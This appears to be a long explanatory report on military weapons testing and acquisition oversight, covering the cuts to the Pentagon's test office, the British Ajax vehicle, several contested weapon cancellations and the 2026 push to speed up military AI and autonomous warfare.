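Some former officials expected the cuts to do little damage. One told Defense One anonymously that the services run the tests and write the first evaluations, while the office checks their plans and gives a second opinion. This official thought the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe and would have worried more about a change in testing standards. Frank Kendall, who had dealt with the office as head of acquisition and as Secretary of the Air Force, called its work valuable but burdensome. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense".

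Others thought the test office existed to provide a second opinion. William LaPlante, head of acquisition under President Biden, said that a service's own testers may lack the influence to get a fault fixed. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the test office, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail". He suspected that the Department wanted to field Golden Dome without awkward test results, but offered no document to support this. Robert Behler, who had run the office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law required, including an annual report that had reached 498 pages.

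GAO's findings a year later mostly support the critics. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. (GAO's table shows that 173 was the number left after the removals, though Breaking Defense describes it as the number before them.) The staff cuts don't account for the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or lost their funding, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention.

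Even with the shorter list, the workload grew from about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian position before the cuts to 3.8 at the January 2026 staffing level. The office's action officers, who each assess particular weapons, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They had particular trouble with electronic warfare, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

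The office also lost rank when more junior staff took over the duties of its deputy directors, who had been senior executives roughly equal in standing to two-star generals. Testers will probably now find it harder to persuade a general to delay a programme.

GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented problems, though it hadn't found an actual case. The lack of cases is somewhat reassuring, but a year is short compared with the life of a weapons programme, and auditors can easily miss problems that nobody documents.

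Congress has objected to the cuts but not reversed them. Senator Roger Wicker, a Republican, told reporters in June 2025 that they amounted to "a reversal of congressional policy". The authorisation act of December 2025 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Congress also gave the office 60 days from the 2026 appropriations act, until early April, to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not sent the report by May. GAO made no formal recommendations but asked legislators to consider whether the deputies should again be senior executives. In June the office was still studying its workload.

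### Losing access to data

The order to end contractor support also cut the action officers off from their own test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses ran the database under contract. Those who had just taken over a departed colleague's programmes needed the data most. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where staff can read classified material. GAO attributes all this to the reorganisation, and nothing in its account indicates that anyone meant to hide test results. GAO suggested that the Department might need its own database.

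By 31 July 2026 the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website, including some that had been public for years. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them. A Department official said that foreign adversaries could use artificial intelligence tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

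The official's worry is reasonable for new reports, since software can now combine scattered details that would once have taken analysts months to put together. It is a weak reason to remove old reports, because any serious adversary will already have copies. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, protested in a letter published in August (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). They pointed out that when a report is classified or restricted, the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified, unrestricted version as well.

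Congress can still read the reports, but it may pay less attention to them. LaPlante said the office used to publish its annual report, the press would pick it up, and then Congress would take notice. Late in 2026 Trump also directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks them for information, according to Defense Daily. It is too early to say whether that will delay or change the contractors' answers.

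Inside the Department, though, access to contractors' data may improve. In an August 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Feinberg demanded more cost and pricing data from contractors and complained that thousands of required cost reports were overdue, according to Federal News Network's *Three initiatives causing industry new concerns about DoD acquisition reforms* (2026). CAPE's estimators depend on those reports. Contractors objected to the extra work, and David Berteau, a former acquisition official, said the memo signalled that the Department didn't trust them. If Feinberg gets the data, his officials will be better able to spot low estimates, but people outside the Department will still know less about whether weapons work.

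### The middle tier

A service can also avoid scrutiny by choosing how to buy. In late 2015 Congress created the middle tier of acquisition, the fast-track pathway on which the E-7 began. One form, rapid prototyping, is meant to produce a prototype that troops can use within five years. The other, rapid fielding, is for proven technology, with production starting within six months and finishing within five years.

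A programme on either path skips the ordinary requirements process. It also doesn't count legally as a major defence acquisition programme, however much it costs, so the Nunn-McCurdy law and the limit on production before testing don't apply to it. The test office can choose to oversee a middle-tier programme, but the law that defines the office's duties doesn't mention the middle-tier pathway.

The case for the middle tier is that the ordinary route is slow. A service that learns after three years that a prototype disappoints its users has spent far less than if it had learned this from a finished weapon after twelve. The pathway works well if a service builds a few examples, tests them honestly and is prepared to cancel the program.

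The action officers told GAO that services could use the middle-tier pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO named no service that had done this, but the test office would struggle to find out. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to watch more of them. GAO also found that many programmes had entered the pathway with immature technology, which suggests that services don't reserve it for weapons that need little testing. In a December 2025 report, GAO found that the Department's middle-tier policies largely failed to involve testers early. Warren and Norcross wrote eight months later that the Department had acted on none of that report's 13 recommendations.

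In November 2025, Hegseth said openly, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Department would accept more failed or wasteful purchases so that troops wouldn't have to fight without new weapons. That can be a good trade when testers find the failures before a weapon reaches a unit. If nobody tests the weapon first, the troops who receive it also take on the acquisition risk.

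### Ajax

The British Army ran into trouble with Ajax, a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds in south Wales, without anyone abolishing an office. The Army ordered 589 and initially expected to use them in 2017, and later in 2020.

During trials of Ajax, crews reported that the noise and vibration were making them ill. The ministry stopped the trials in late 2020, restarted them, and stopped them again in 2021. David King, the ministry's head of health and safety, investigated and reported that December. About 310 soldiers had been exposed, and doctors had recommended lasting limits on noise exposure for eleven of them, although seven of those had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax. King found that staff had raised the problem in writing as early as 2018. The Army had not believed it was harming anyone, because it expected soldiers to put up with discomfort.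 The Ministry of Defence (2022) acknowledged failings in how it had handled the safety concerns and in its buying system generally.

The ministry then asked a barrister, Clive Sheldon, to find out why the warnings had not reached senior levels. According to Civil Service World, he reported in 2023 that people on the "shopfloor" often understood the vehicle's problems better than their superiors did, but that their views "were not fully included, and were too easily dismissed". Senior officials and ministers were therefore surprised in late 2020 and early 2021 to learn how much trouble the programme was in. The target of having vehicles ready in 2020 had added to the pressure. People who wanted to be heard had to go outside the chain of command, and Sheldon thought the ministry relied too much on individuals having the courage to do so. He found errors of judgement but no misconduct, according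 to BBC News' *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*, and made 24 recommendations.

Much the same thing happened two years later. In September 2025 the Army declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, the point at which a first squadron can deploy, as Pollard (2026) told Parliament in *General Dynamics*. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, was due to announce this on 5 November. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the day before, he took the unusual step of asking the programme's head, three of the Army's most senior officers and the head of procurement whether the vehicle was safe. They reassured him. The head of the Army and the acting head of procurement did so in writing, UK Defence Journal reports.

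Later that month, between 33 and 35 soldiers, depending on the account, reported symptoms of noise and vibration injury during an exercise on Salisbury Plain. Pollard halted training with the vehicle, and in December he halted all trials. In January 2026, after a review found that safety problems "were not elevated to an appropriate level", he withdrew the vehicle's operating status and the head of the programme left the post, according to *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026).

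The engineering evidence is less one-sided. Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that the Army's safety investigators had found a combination of factors behind the symptoms, rather than a single cause. According to UK Parliament, a panel of 51 experts agreed with the investigators that the vehicle is safe if the Army operates and maintains it within set limits. That answers part of the soldiers' objection, but it assumes that crews can keep the vehicles within those limits, and a further review gave reasons to doubt that they can.

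Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's projects authority, published that review on 30 November 2026. He found that design and build faults made Ajax unreliable, hard to operate and difficult to maintain when the Army declared it ready. Leaders had often disregarded staff's concerns, LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* reports. Some soldiers who tested the vehicle felt the Army had used them as "crash test dummies", according to Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*. But Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers and instead blamed optimism and poor communication, Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports.

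If Simcock is right, Pollard could not have solved the problem by asking more firmly. The people he asked seem to have believed what they told him, much as Smith's account of motivated belief would predict. Replacing them may not help either, since Simcock noted that Sheldon had already found many of the same failings and that the programme's entire leadership had changed between the two reviews.

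The government is keeping Ajax and has added £2.2 billion to its budget, bringing it to about £8.5 billion. Felstead presents the added money as the cost of fixing the vehicle, but Pollard said most of it pays for maintenance and support that the ministry had always planned. The rest will go on improvements such as better crew comfort, if they pass their trials. Limited training has resumed, and General Dynamics must report to Pollard's office every 30 days on the quality of its work. Pollard says the ministry now encourages "candour over reassurance", a lesson it could have learned from Sheldon three years earlier.

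### Burton and the Bradley

James Burton, a US Air Force colonel, got his warning through by going around his superiors. In the early 1980s he worked on weapons testing in the office of the Secretary of Defense. The Army was buying the Bradley, an aluminium-armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle along with its own fuel and missiles. Burton wanted testers to fire real anti-tank weapons at a fully loaded Bradley and measure what would happen to the people inside.

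The Army's laboratory preferred to shoot at parts of the vehicle and put the results into computer models. This was reasonable, since vehicles are expensive, each can burn only once, and a fire destroys the evidence of what else the hit did. But Burton was worried about fire and explosion, and the models had little real data on either. According to his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), for some early shots the Army filled the fuel tanks with water and left out the live ammunition. Burton was a party to the dispute, and the Army contested much of his account.

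In 1984 the Air Force ordered Burton to Alaska, then backed down after members of Congress complained. He kept writing memos about the tests, and copies reached legislators and reporters. Two years later the Air Force told him to accept another transfer or retire, and he retired.

Congress passed the live-fire testing law that autumn. It requires testers to fire at a vehicle "configured for combat", which the law defines as carrying all its normal fuel and explosives, using the kinds of munitions an enemy would probably use. Testers must also give priority to assessing the danger to the crew. The Army added armour and liners to catch flying fragments, and changed how the Bradley stored ammunition. GAO later reported that 20 Bradleys were destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War, 17 of them by American fire. Enemy fire destroyed too few to show how much the changes helped, though crews told GAO they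 felt safer in the improved version.

Burton succeeded partly because his allies in Congress could withhold money from the Bradley, so the Army had to answer him. British Ajax crews could complain to their commanders, but Parliament has no comparable control over a single vehicle's budget. Burton's case also supports Sheldon's criticism of relying on individual courage, because Burton lost his career even though he won the argument. The live-fire law was meant to make such sacrifices unnecessary by giving the job to an office. The test office has had that job since 1994, but GAO lists live-fire testing among the work that office now has less capacity to oversee.

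## When objections prevailed, and when they were wrong

Most of the weapons described so far survived their critics' objections, which is partly why people still write about them. There is little to write about when officials quietly stop a programme after a bad test, or when a weapon is sound and its critics were mistaken. Readers who rely on famous cases will therefore probably overestimate both how often sponsors win and how often the experts they defeat are right.

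The evidence is also lopsided, because a country can see how a weapon performs only if its sponsors win and it gets built. When objectors stop a weapon before anyone builds it, nobody can be sure they were right.

### What the counts of cancelled programmes show

The best count of cancellations comes from McNicol's *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (2017). Of 312 major American programmes that entered full development between fiscal years 1965 and 2009, 58 were cancelled. He traces 23 of these cancellations to the Secretary of Defense's office, 21 to the services, 10 to Congress and 4 to the White House. The split is rough because he assigned a cancellation to the Secretary's office when he found no evidence that anyone else had started it. A service may also cancel a weapon because it expects the Secretary or Congress to do so anyway and wants to decide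 where the money goes.

Tight budgets seem to explain more of these cancellations than bad cost records do. Of the 58 cancellations, 32 came during two periods of falling procurement budgets that lasted 14 years in total, and 26 came in the other 38 years. Yet 43 of 156 completed programmes had unit cost growth of at least 50 per cent. McNicol could estimate cost growth for 25 of the cancelled programmes, and only 10 had reached that level, though late reporting probably hides some of the growth. Technical objections may still help decide which weapons are cancelled when money is short, but the count doesn't record objections.

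The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Why the Pentagon Spent $46B on 12 Weapon Programs it Never Finished* covers 2001 to 2011. Breaking Defense reports that the largest item was $18.1 billion for the Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned family of networked vehicles, and that some of the 12 programmes produced useful technology. Fort Worth Business Press' *Pentagon spent $58 billion on weaponry it ended up canceling* reports that the Defense Department later counted 22 cancelled programmes, about a sixth of the major weapons in advanced development between 1997 and 2015, which had cost $58.3 billion since 2002. These totals overlap, and they leave out what the government saved by not finishing the weapons.

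They also leave out weapons that the government bought in much smaller numbers than planned. POGO points out that the Navy planned 32 Zumwalt destroyers and bought three. In McNicol's data, 24 of 162 completed programmes delivered less than half of the planned quantity. His count of cancellations probably excludes the two best-known recent victories over a service, because the Crusader howitzer had not yet entered full development and the F-22 fighter was already in service.

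### The Crusader howitzer

In the 1980s the Army began developing the Crusader, a large, self-loading gun on an armoured, tracked vehicle, to match Soviet artillery. In January 2000 a prototype fired 60 rounds at almost ten a minute. By 2002 the Army had spent about $2 billion on the Crusader and planned to buy 480 for at least $11 billion in total and equip the first units in 2008.

Hodgson's *Deciding to Buy* (2010) reconstructs the dispute over the Army's Crusader howitzer from interviews and archives. Hodgson worked in the Secretary of Defense's office, but he criticises both sides. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary, wanted forces that could deploy quickly and hit targets precisely. The Crusader weighed about 40 tons, twice the target for the Army's planned new vehicles, which were due to start arriving in 2008 and would eventually replace it. Most of the Army's studies compared the Crusader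 with other howitzers, but the head of the office that later became CAPE also considered rockets, aircraft and naval weapons, and in April 2002 he recommended cancelling it. Rumsfeld opposed the gun without ever claiming that it would fail. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rumsfeld, Army Chief at Odds on Weapon System*, he called it "a good piece of equipment" and said the remaining $9 billion would do more good elsewhere.

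Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, at first thought the critics overstated their case. According to Hodgson, he changed his mind partly because he stopped trusting the Army. Days after he asked about speeding up Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, his advisers noticed that the Army seemed to be delaying it. The Army also changed the shell so that only the Crusader could fire it, which would have made Excalibur, one of the main alternatives to the Crusader, depend on it.

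Rumsfeld approved the cancellation on 29 April. Thomas White, the Secretary of the Army, apparently believed he had won 30 days for another study, but Wolfowitz told him the next day that the decision stood. Congress soon received faxed Army talking points accusing Rumsfeld of endangering soldiers' lives. A mid-level Army appointee resigned after an inspector general's inquiry. On 8 May White sat near Rumsfeld at a press conference and said the Army would carry out the decision, "Full stop. Period", as the Los Angeles Times' *Rumsfeld Decides to Kill Artillery System* reported.

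The Crusader's supporters in Congress included J.C. Watts, a House Republican leader from Oklahoma, where workers would assemble the gun and the Army trains its artillerymen. The House Armed Services Committee told the Defense Department to change nothing until the Army finished comparing alternatives. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told senators that precise weapons don't help much against an enemy whose position is only roughly known. But Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman leaned towards supporting Rumsfeld, and the White House warned that President George W. Bush's advisers would recommend vetoing any law that blocked the gun's cancellation.

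In June the Senate voted 96 to 3 to let the Army finish its study before anyone redirected the Crusader money. Government Executive's *Senate votes to let Army study Crusader alternatives* (2002) described the vote as a rebuff to Rumsfeld. But senators also accepted an amendment by John Warner that let Rumsfeld move the money after notifying Congress, which Warner said would remove the veto threat. *Crusader XM2001 Self-Propelled Howitzer* (Bruner and Bowman, 2002) reports that House appropriators agreed to the cancellation and added $173 million for a successor using Crusader technology. The Crusader's builder, United Defense, later won a contract for a lighter cannon, according to Army Technology.

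The objectors were right that guided shells and rockets would be useful, and the Army has both. But they were too optimistic about the lighter cannon, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. The Army still relies on upgraded versions of the M109 howitzer from the 1960s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Self-Propelled Howitzer Modernization (SPH-M) Program* (2026), the Army is now on its fourth attempt to replace the M109, and as of February it planned to award a contract by July. The war in Ukraine, where both sides have fired enormous numbers of shells, also gives some support to Shinseki's argument for massed fire.

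### The F-22 fighter

The F-22 is a stealth fighter designed mainly to shoot down other aircraft. The Air Force had long wanted 381. In April 2009 Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, proposed to end production at 187, arguing that these were enough and that the newer F-35 would supply the rest of the country's stealth fighters.

Gates's side offered little analysis to support a fleet of 187 aircraft. General John Corley, who led the Air Force's combat command, wrote to a senator that he knew of no study showing that 187 would be enough, and that so small a fleet would put the national strategy at high risk. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that exhaustive analysis supported the figure, then had to retract the claim, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2009). The magazine's publisher, the Air Force Association,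 was campaigning for the aircraft and called 187 "a budget-driven number" in its *AFA Rebuttal to Sec Gates' Speech* (2009).

General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, put the military requirement for F-22s at 243, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He and Michael Donley, the Secretary of the Air Force, nevertheless accepted 187, because Donley thought restoring the F-22 would take more than $13 billion from higher priorities. Gates's decision was therefore a judgement about priorities, and the technical evidence didn't clearly favour it.

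Gates had appointed Air Force leaders who were sympathetic to him. In June 2008 he had forced out their predecessors, Secretary of the Air Force Michael Wynne and chief of staff General Michael Moseley. He cited the mishandling of nuclear weapons and components, but both men had also pressed for more F-22s. Hodgson reports that Gates also asked the service chiefs to sign nondisclosure agreements while he prepared the 2010 budget. As a result, the F-22 had no serving chief to plead for it as General Gray had for the V-22.

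President Barack Obama also promised to veto any bill that paid for more F-22s. This was his first veto threat, according to Ensign's *Veto Threat Spurs F-22 Cuts*. The House had added $369 million towards another 12 aircraft, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had added $1.75 billion for seven. The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, joined McCain in proposing to remove the money, then withdrew the amendment when he seemed short of votes. Vice-President Joe Biden lobbied his former colleagues. On 21 July the Senate voted 58 to 40 to stop production, and Congress accepted the decision that autumn. Lockheed Martin closed the assembly line and stored the tools.

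Gates's forecasts were poor. That July he predicted that China would have no comparable fighters by 2020 and only "a handful" by 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but China's J-20 entered service in 2017. His June prediction of "a few hundred" Chinese aircraft by 2025 was closer. He also expected the United States to have nearly 1,100 F-35s and F-22s by 2020, Inside Defense reported, but the F-35 came late and the actual number was far lower. The Air Force did no better, expecting in 2000 to field over 1,600 such fighters by 2020, according to its report *The State of the Air Force* (2009). No war has yet tested whether 187 F-22s were enough.

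### Weapons the Army gave up itself

The Army ended one attempt to replace the M109 without being ordered to by the Secretary. The Extended Range Cannon Artillery programme, which began in 2018, aimed to raise the range from 30 to 70 kilometres, and a prototype hit a target at that distance. But the gun's barrel wore out after relatively few shots. Although its officers still wanted the longer range, the Army ended the programme in April 2024 and invited five firms to demonstrate existing howitzers.

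The M10 Booker is a less clear case. General Dynamics built it to give light infantry a vehicle with a tank-like gun. The Army wanted something that could go where heavy tanks couldn't, but the Booker weighed about 40 tons. The Army stopped buying it in June 2025, after the first deliveries, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll admitted that the service had got the design wrong.

Hegseth had told the Army weeks earlier to cancel ineffective or redundant programmes, so the decision wasn't entirely the Army's own. The Army also had reason to fear the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office. According to *Canceled Program Power Rankings*, by the blogger austinegray, Army leaders announced, "We will DOGE ourselves". McNicol's warning about services that cancel a weapon before someone else does may well apply here.

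### What the successful cancellations had in common

Five contested cancellations suggest some conditions for success:

| Weapon | Stage | Service leaders | President | Other work for the builder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-1, 1977 | Prototypes flying | Wanted it, then obeyed | Made the decision | Little to replace it | Stopped until 1981 |
| V-22, 1989 | Prototypes flying | Wanted it | Left it out of budgets, signed laws funding it | No clear replacement | Survived |
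| Crusader, 2002 | Prototype firing | Wanted it, then obeyed | Veto threat | Lighter cannon | Stopped |
| F-22, 2009 | Full production | Accepted the limit | Veto threat | F-35 | Stopped at 187 |
| E-7, 2025 | Prototypes on contract | Sided with the Secretary | Left it out of the budget, signed a ban on ending it | No clear replacement | Survived |

A president's willingness to fight for a cancellation fits the outcomes best. Carter cancelled the B-1 himself, and the White House threatened vetoes over the Crusader and the F-22. Nobody backed the cancellation of the V-22 or the E-7 that firmly.

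However, when the Crusader and the F-22 were stopped, United Defense could hope to build the lighter cannon, and Lockheed Martin already had the F-35. We can't tell from these two cases whether the veto threat or the prospect of other work mattered more. Carter cancelled the B-1 without giving Rockwell a comparable project, and his decision held while he was in office, but his successor reversed it. This one case is weak evidence that a president may be able to stop a weapon alone, and that other work for its suppliers may help to keep it stopped.

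The stage of production only partly explains which programmes survived. Congress ended the F-22 in full production and saved the V-22 before production had begun. Only one of McNicol's 58 cancelled programmes had reached full production, largely because his definition excludes most weapons that reached ordinary units.

Unity within the service doesn't decide the outcome either. The Army's leaders wanted the Crusader but couldn't save it, and the Air Force's leaders tried to get rid of the Global Hawk Block 30 but failed. Budget pressure matters across McNicol's whole sample, but it doesn't predict the outcomes of these cases. The V-22 survived a period when the government cancelled 21 other programmes, and the Crusader was cancelled while defence spending was rising.

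Individuals may account for some of the difference. McNicol attributes at least four cancellations to Gates personally, and Hodgson thinks a determined Secretary can win individual disputes but rarely a long campaign. In *The Bomber Will Always Get Through*, Young (2022) offers a broader explanation based on the B-2 and B-21 bombers. He argues that a programme starts when bureaucratic politics, technology, party politics and strategic need all favour it, and that the B-2 ended early when they no longer did. This is plausible, but a theory with four factors and only two aircraft could explain almost any result afterwards.

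### When the objectors were wrong

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was impossible and would remain so for many years. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Bush had good reasons for doubt in 1945, when atomic bombs were very heavy and long-range rockets would have missed by miles. Hydrogen bombs later solved much of the problem, because they became light enough for a missile to carry and powerful enough to destroy a target with a near miss. Bush's mistake was to extend his judgement of existing technology over many years in which the technology was likely to change.

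Testers can also measure a weapon correctly and misjudge its value. In October 2001 the test office reported that the Predator, a slow unmanned aircraft, was neither effective nor suitable for its missions because it performed poorly in bad weather and broke down too often. That same month, armed Predators attacked targets in Afghanistan, and commanders soon wanted far more of them. The testers were right about the faults, and many Predators crashed. But the testers judged the aircraft against written requirements, which gave too little weight to its ability to watch one place for hours and strike it at once.

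The services have also resisted useful weapons, especially ones that threatened a weapon they preferred. In the early 1970s the Air Force was developing a small pilotless jet to fly alongside bombers as a decoy. According to Hodgson, it resisted adding a warhead because it feared people would promote the armed version as a missile that bombers could fire from a safe distance. In 1972 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the jet as both a decoy and a missile, but the Air Force pursued only the decoy, and the programme ended a year later. Air-launched cruise missiles later became a main weapon of the B-52, which fired them at Iraq on the first night of the 1991 war.

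Drones met similar resistance. Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained in 2008 that getting the services to send more of them to Iraq and Afghanistan had been like pulling teeth. In this case a civilian official demanded the weapon and the services objected, so outside analysts and officials aren't always the sceptics.

### Whether innovation needs advocates

Cases like these support the argument that new weapons need determined advocates inside a service. A new weapon has no combat record and its first version usually performs badly, so a neutral review could easily reject it in favour of an improved version of something familiar. General Bernard Schriever pushed the intercontinental missile through an Air Force whose leaders mostly identified it with bombers, and General John Jumper pressed for arming the Predator. Stephen Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that peacetime innovation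 depends on senior officers who create a path to promotion for younger ones working on the new way of fighting. Outsiders who fund a weapon can't easily create that path.

A bolder version of the argument is that some deception is justified too. Harvey Sapolsky found in *The Polaris System Development* (1972) that the Navy office building the first submarine-launched ballistic missiles advertised an advanced scheduling method that its own engineers often didn't rely on. The method impressed outsiders and helped keep them from interfering. Polaris went to sea on time and worked. According to this argument, rivals in the Navy might have taken the program's money if its managers had exposed every uncertainty.

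But Polaris also had high national priority and plenty of money, so its success doesn't show that the deception was necessary. The history of acquisition reform is better evidence. Packard's 1969 reforms included a "fly before you buy" policy, which required programmes to do more to prove critical technology before full development. McNicol (2018) reports in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* that average unit cost growth fell from about 74 to 37 per cent. He attributes a substantial part of the fall to a change in contracts, but thinks the policy probably helped too.

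McNicol found no statistically significant change in the cancellation rate, which was 12.5 per cent for programmes approved between 1965 and 1969 and 15.1 per cent for those approved between 1970 and 1980. If honest testing killed new weapons, the rate should have risen significantly. The figures can't settle the matter, because they leave out ideas that were dropped before full development, and a demand for proof would do the most damage at that early stage. But an advocate can argue for a weapon's promise, ask for money to build prototypes and admit that the final cost is uncertain, all without giving a false estimate or skipping a test.

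Concealment can also backfire, as it did for the Army when Wolfowitz came to suspect it of slowing down Excalibur to protect the Crusader. But honest advocates will be at a disadvantage as long as their rivals practise buy-in. Officials can remove that disadvantage only by holding every competing programme to the same standard of evidence.

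## Who presses for faster military AI, and by what means

The military services promoted most of the weapons described so far, and their critics included civilian officials. With artificial intelligence (AI), however, the Secretary of Defense is pressing hardest for speed, much as an earlier secretary, Robert Gates, pressed the services for more drones. The doubts come from testers, auditors, outside researchers and, in one case, a supplier.

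Military AI covers two kinds of purchase. One is the frontier model, a general-purpose system such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Companies build these models for the commercial market, and the Defense Department uses them for work ranging from drafting contracts to choosing targets. The other is the autonomous weapon or vehicle, such as a drone that can steer itself or pick out a target. Officials tend to argue for both at once, although evidence for one often has little bearing on the other.

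### The strategy of January 2026

In an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to become an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to set the pace. One would develop software agents to help plan and fight battles, and another would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

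In the memorandum, Hegseth told officials to act before they had settled their doubts, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what its designers and users intend. If he meant it in that sense, he was accepting that some models would not do this. But he didn't define the word, and he may have meant agreement among the Department's own offices.

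Hegseth backed this preference with rules. He listed testing, certification, contracting and security approvals among the "blockers" to eliminate. He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Emil Michael, the under-secretary for research and engineering, and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He also told the Department's AI office to get new models to users within 30 days of their public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion", which gives companies that deliver quickly an advantage in winning contracts, but he set no similar criterion for reliability.

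The memorandum also shifts the burden of proof. In ordinary procurement a sponsor has to show that a weapon is ready, but under the new rules an official who refuses the AI office's request for data has to justify the refusal within seven days. Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a review by CAPE's director, who can recommend changes to their funding. CAPE's predecessors questioned whether the V-22 and the Crusader were worth buying, but Hegseth is using the office to enforce adoption.

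The board can't waive laws, so a drone programme large enough to count as a major programme must still complete the operational testing that the law requires before full production. That requirement does little to restrain frontier models, because the Department mostly buys them as a service and they have no production line. The Department's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is policy rather than law, so in principle the board could waive parts of it.

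Hegseth announced the board in a speech at SpaceX headquarters, calling it a "SWAT team" and promising that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Department does not seem to have published a list of its waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether the board has removed pointless paperwork or useful checks. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks credits officials with removing obstacles that should have gone long ago, but doesn't identify a particular waiver. It also reports that the Department missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and has said nothing since about the projects' progress.

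President Trump strengthened the policy with a national security memorandum on 5 June. He called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for putting new models into use within a month. One of the memorandum's four aims is assurance, which means checking that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful. But War on the Rocks points out that Trump made no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. He did order standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts, which could help if Congress pays for them.

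### The money for autonomous warfare

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator, an earlier effort to field cheap drones quickly (Breaking Defense, 2026). The group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. The Department asked for up to $54.6 billion for 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2026), more than 240 times as much.

Some of this increase probably comes from putting existing work under a new heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together $53.6 billion for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* gives the breakdown:

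| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9bn |
| Defending against drones | $14.4bn |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5bn |
| Getting autonomous systems to work together | $4.5bn |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3bn |

Only about 8 per cent of the $54 billion request is specifically for autonomy. Many of the drones in the first row will carry some AI, but the table doesn't show how much.

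The administration sought the $53.6 billion through reconciliation, along with $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk. The House Appropriations Committee offered the group $1 billion, about the amount requested outside reconciliation. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an extra $3 billion, spread across the services. Both offers fall far short of the request, though even the House figure would more than quadruple the group's budget.

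In October Hegseth still hoped for reconciliation money. By then the House had passed a budget resolution that allowed only $60 billion for defence, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*. By early December the larger bill seemed unable to advance, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

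Congressional committees object more to how the Department of Defense asked for the money than to the technology. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticizes the "lagging pace" at which the Department buys new technology. It also notes that the Department had committed only half of the previous year's reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it, so a lack of money can't be the only cause of the slow pace.

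Hegseth calls the $50 billion a one-time investment, but he wants to go from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. A force of that size would need operators, repairs and replacements every year. Presenting this continuing cost as a single payment has much the same effect as buy-in, whether or not he intends it.

The services have reasons to be wary. Michael has said that the Department may give up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones if Congress refuses the money. Hegseth also plans a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command with its own power to buy equipment, which is normally limited to the services and a few other organisations. The Senate Armed Services Committee backed a command for autonomous systems in June, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), but the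 head of the House committee has signalled doubts, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress agrees, autonomous weapons will have senior officers whose careers depend on them, as bombers did under LeMay. Those officers could help a good new weapon survive a hostile service, as Stephen Rosen's work on innovation would predict, but they could also protect a bad one.

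### Counting users

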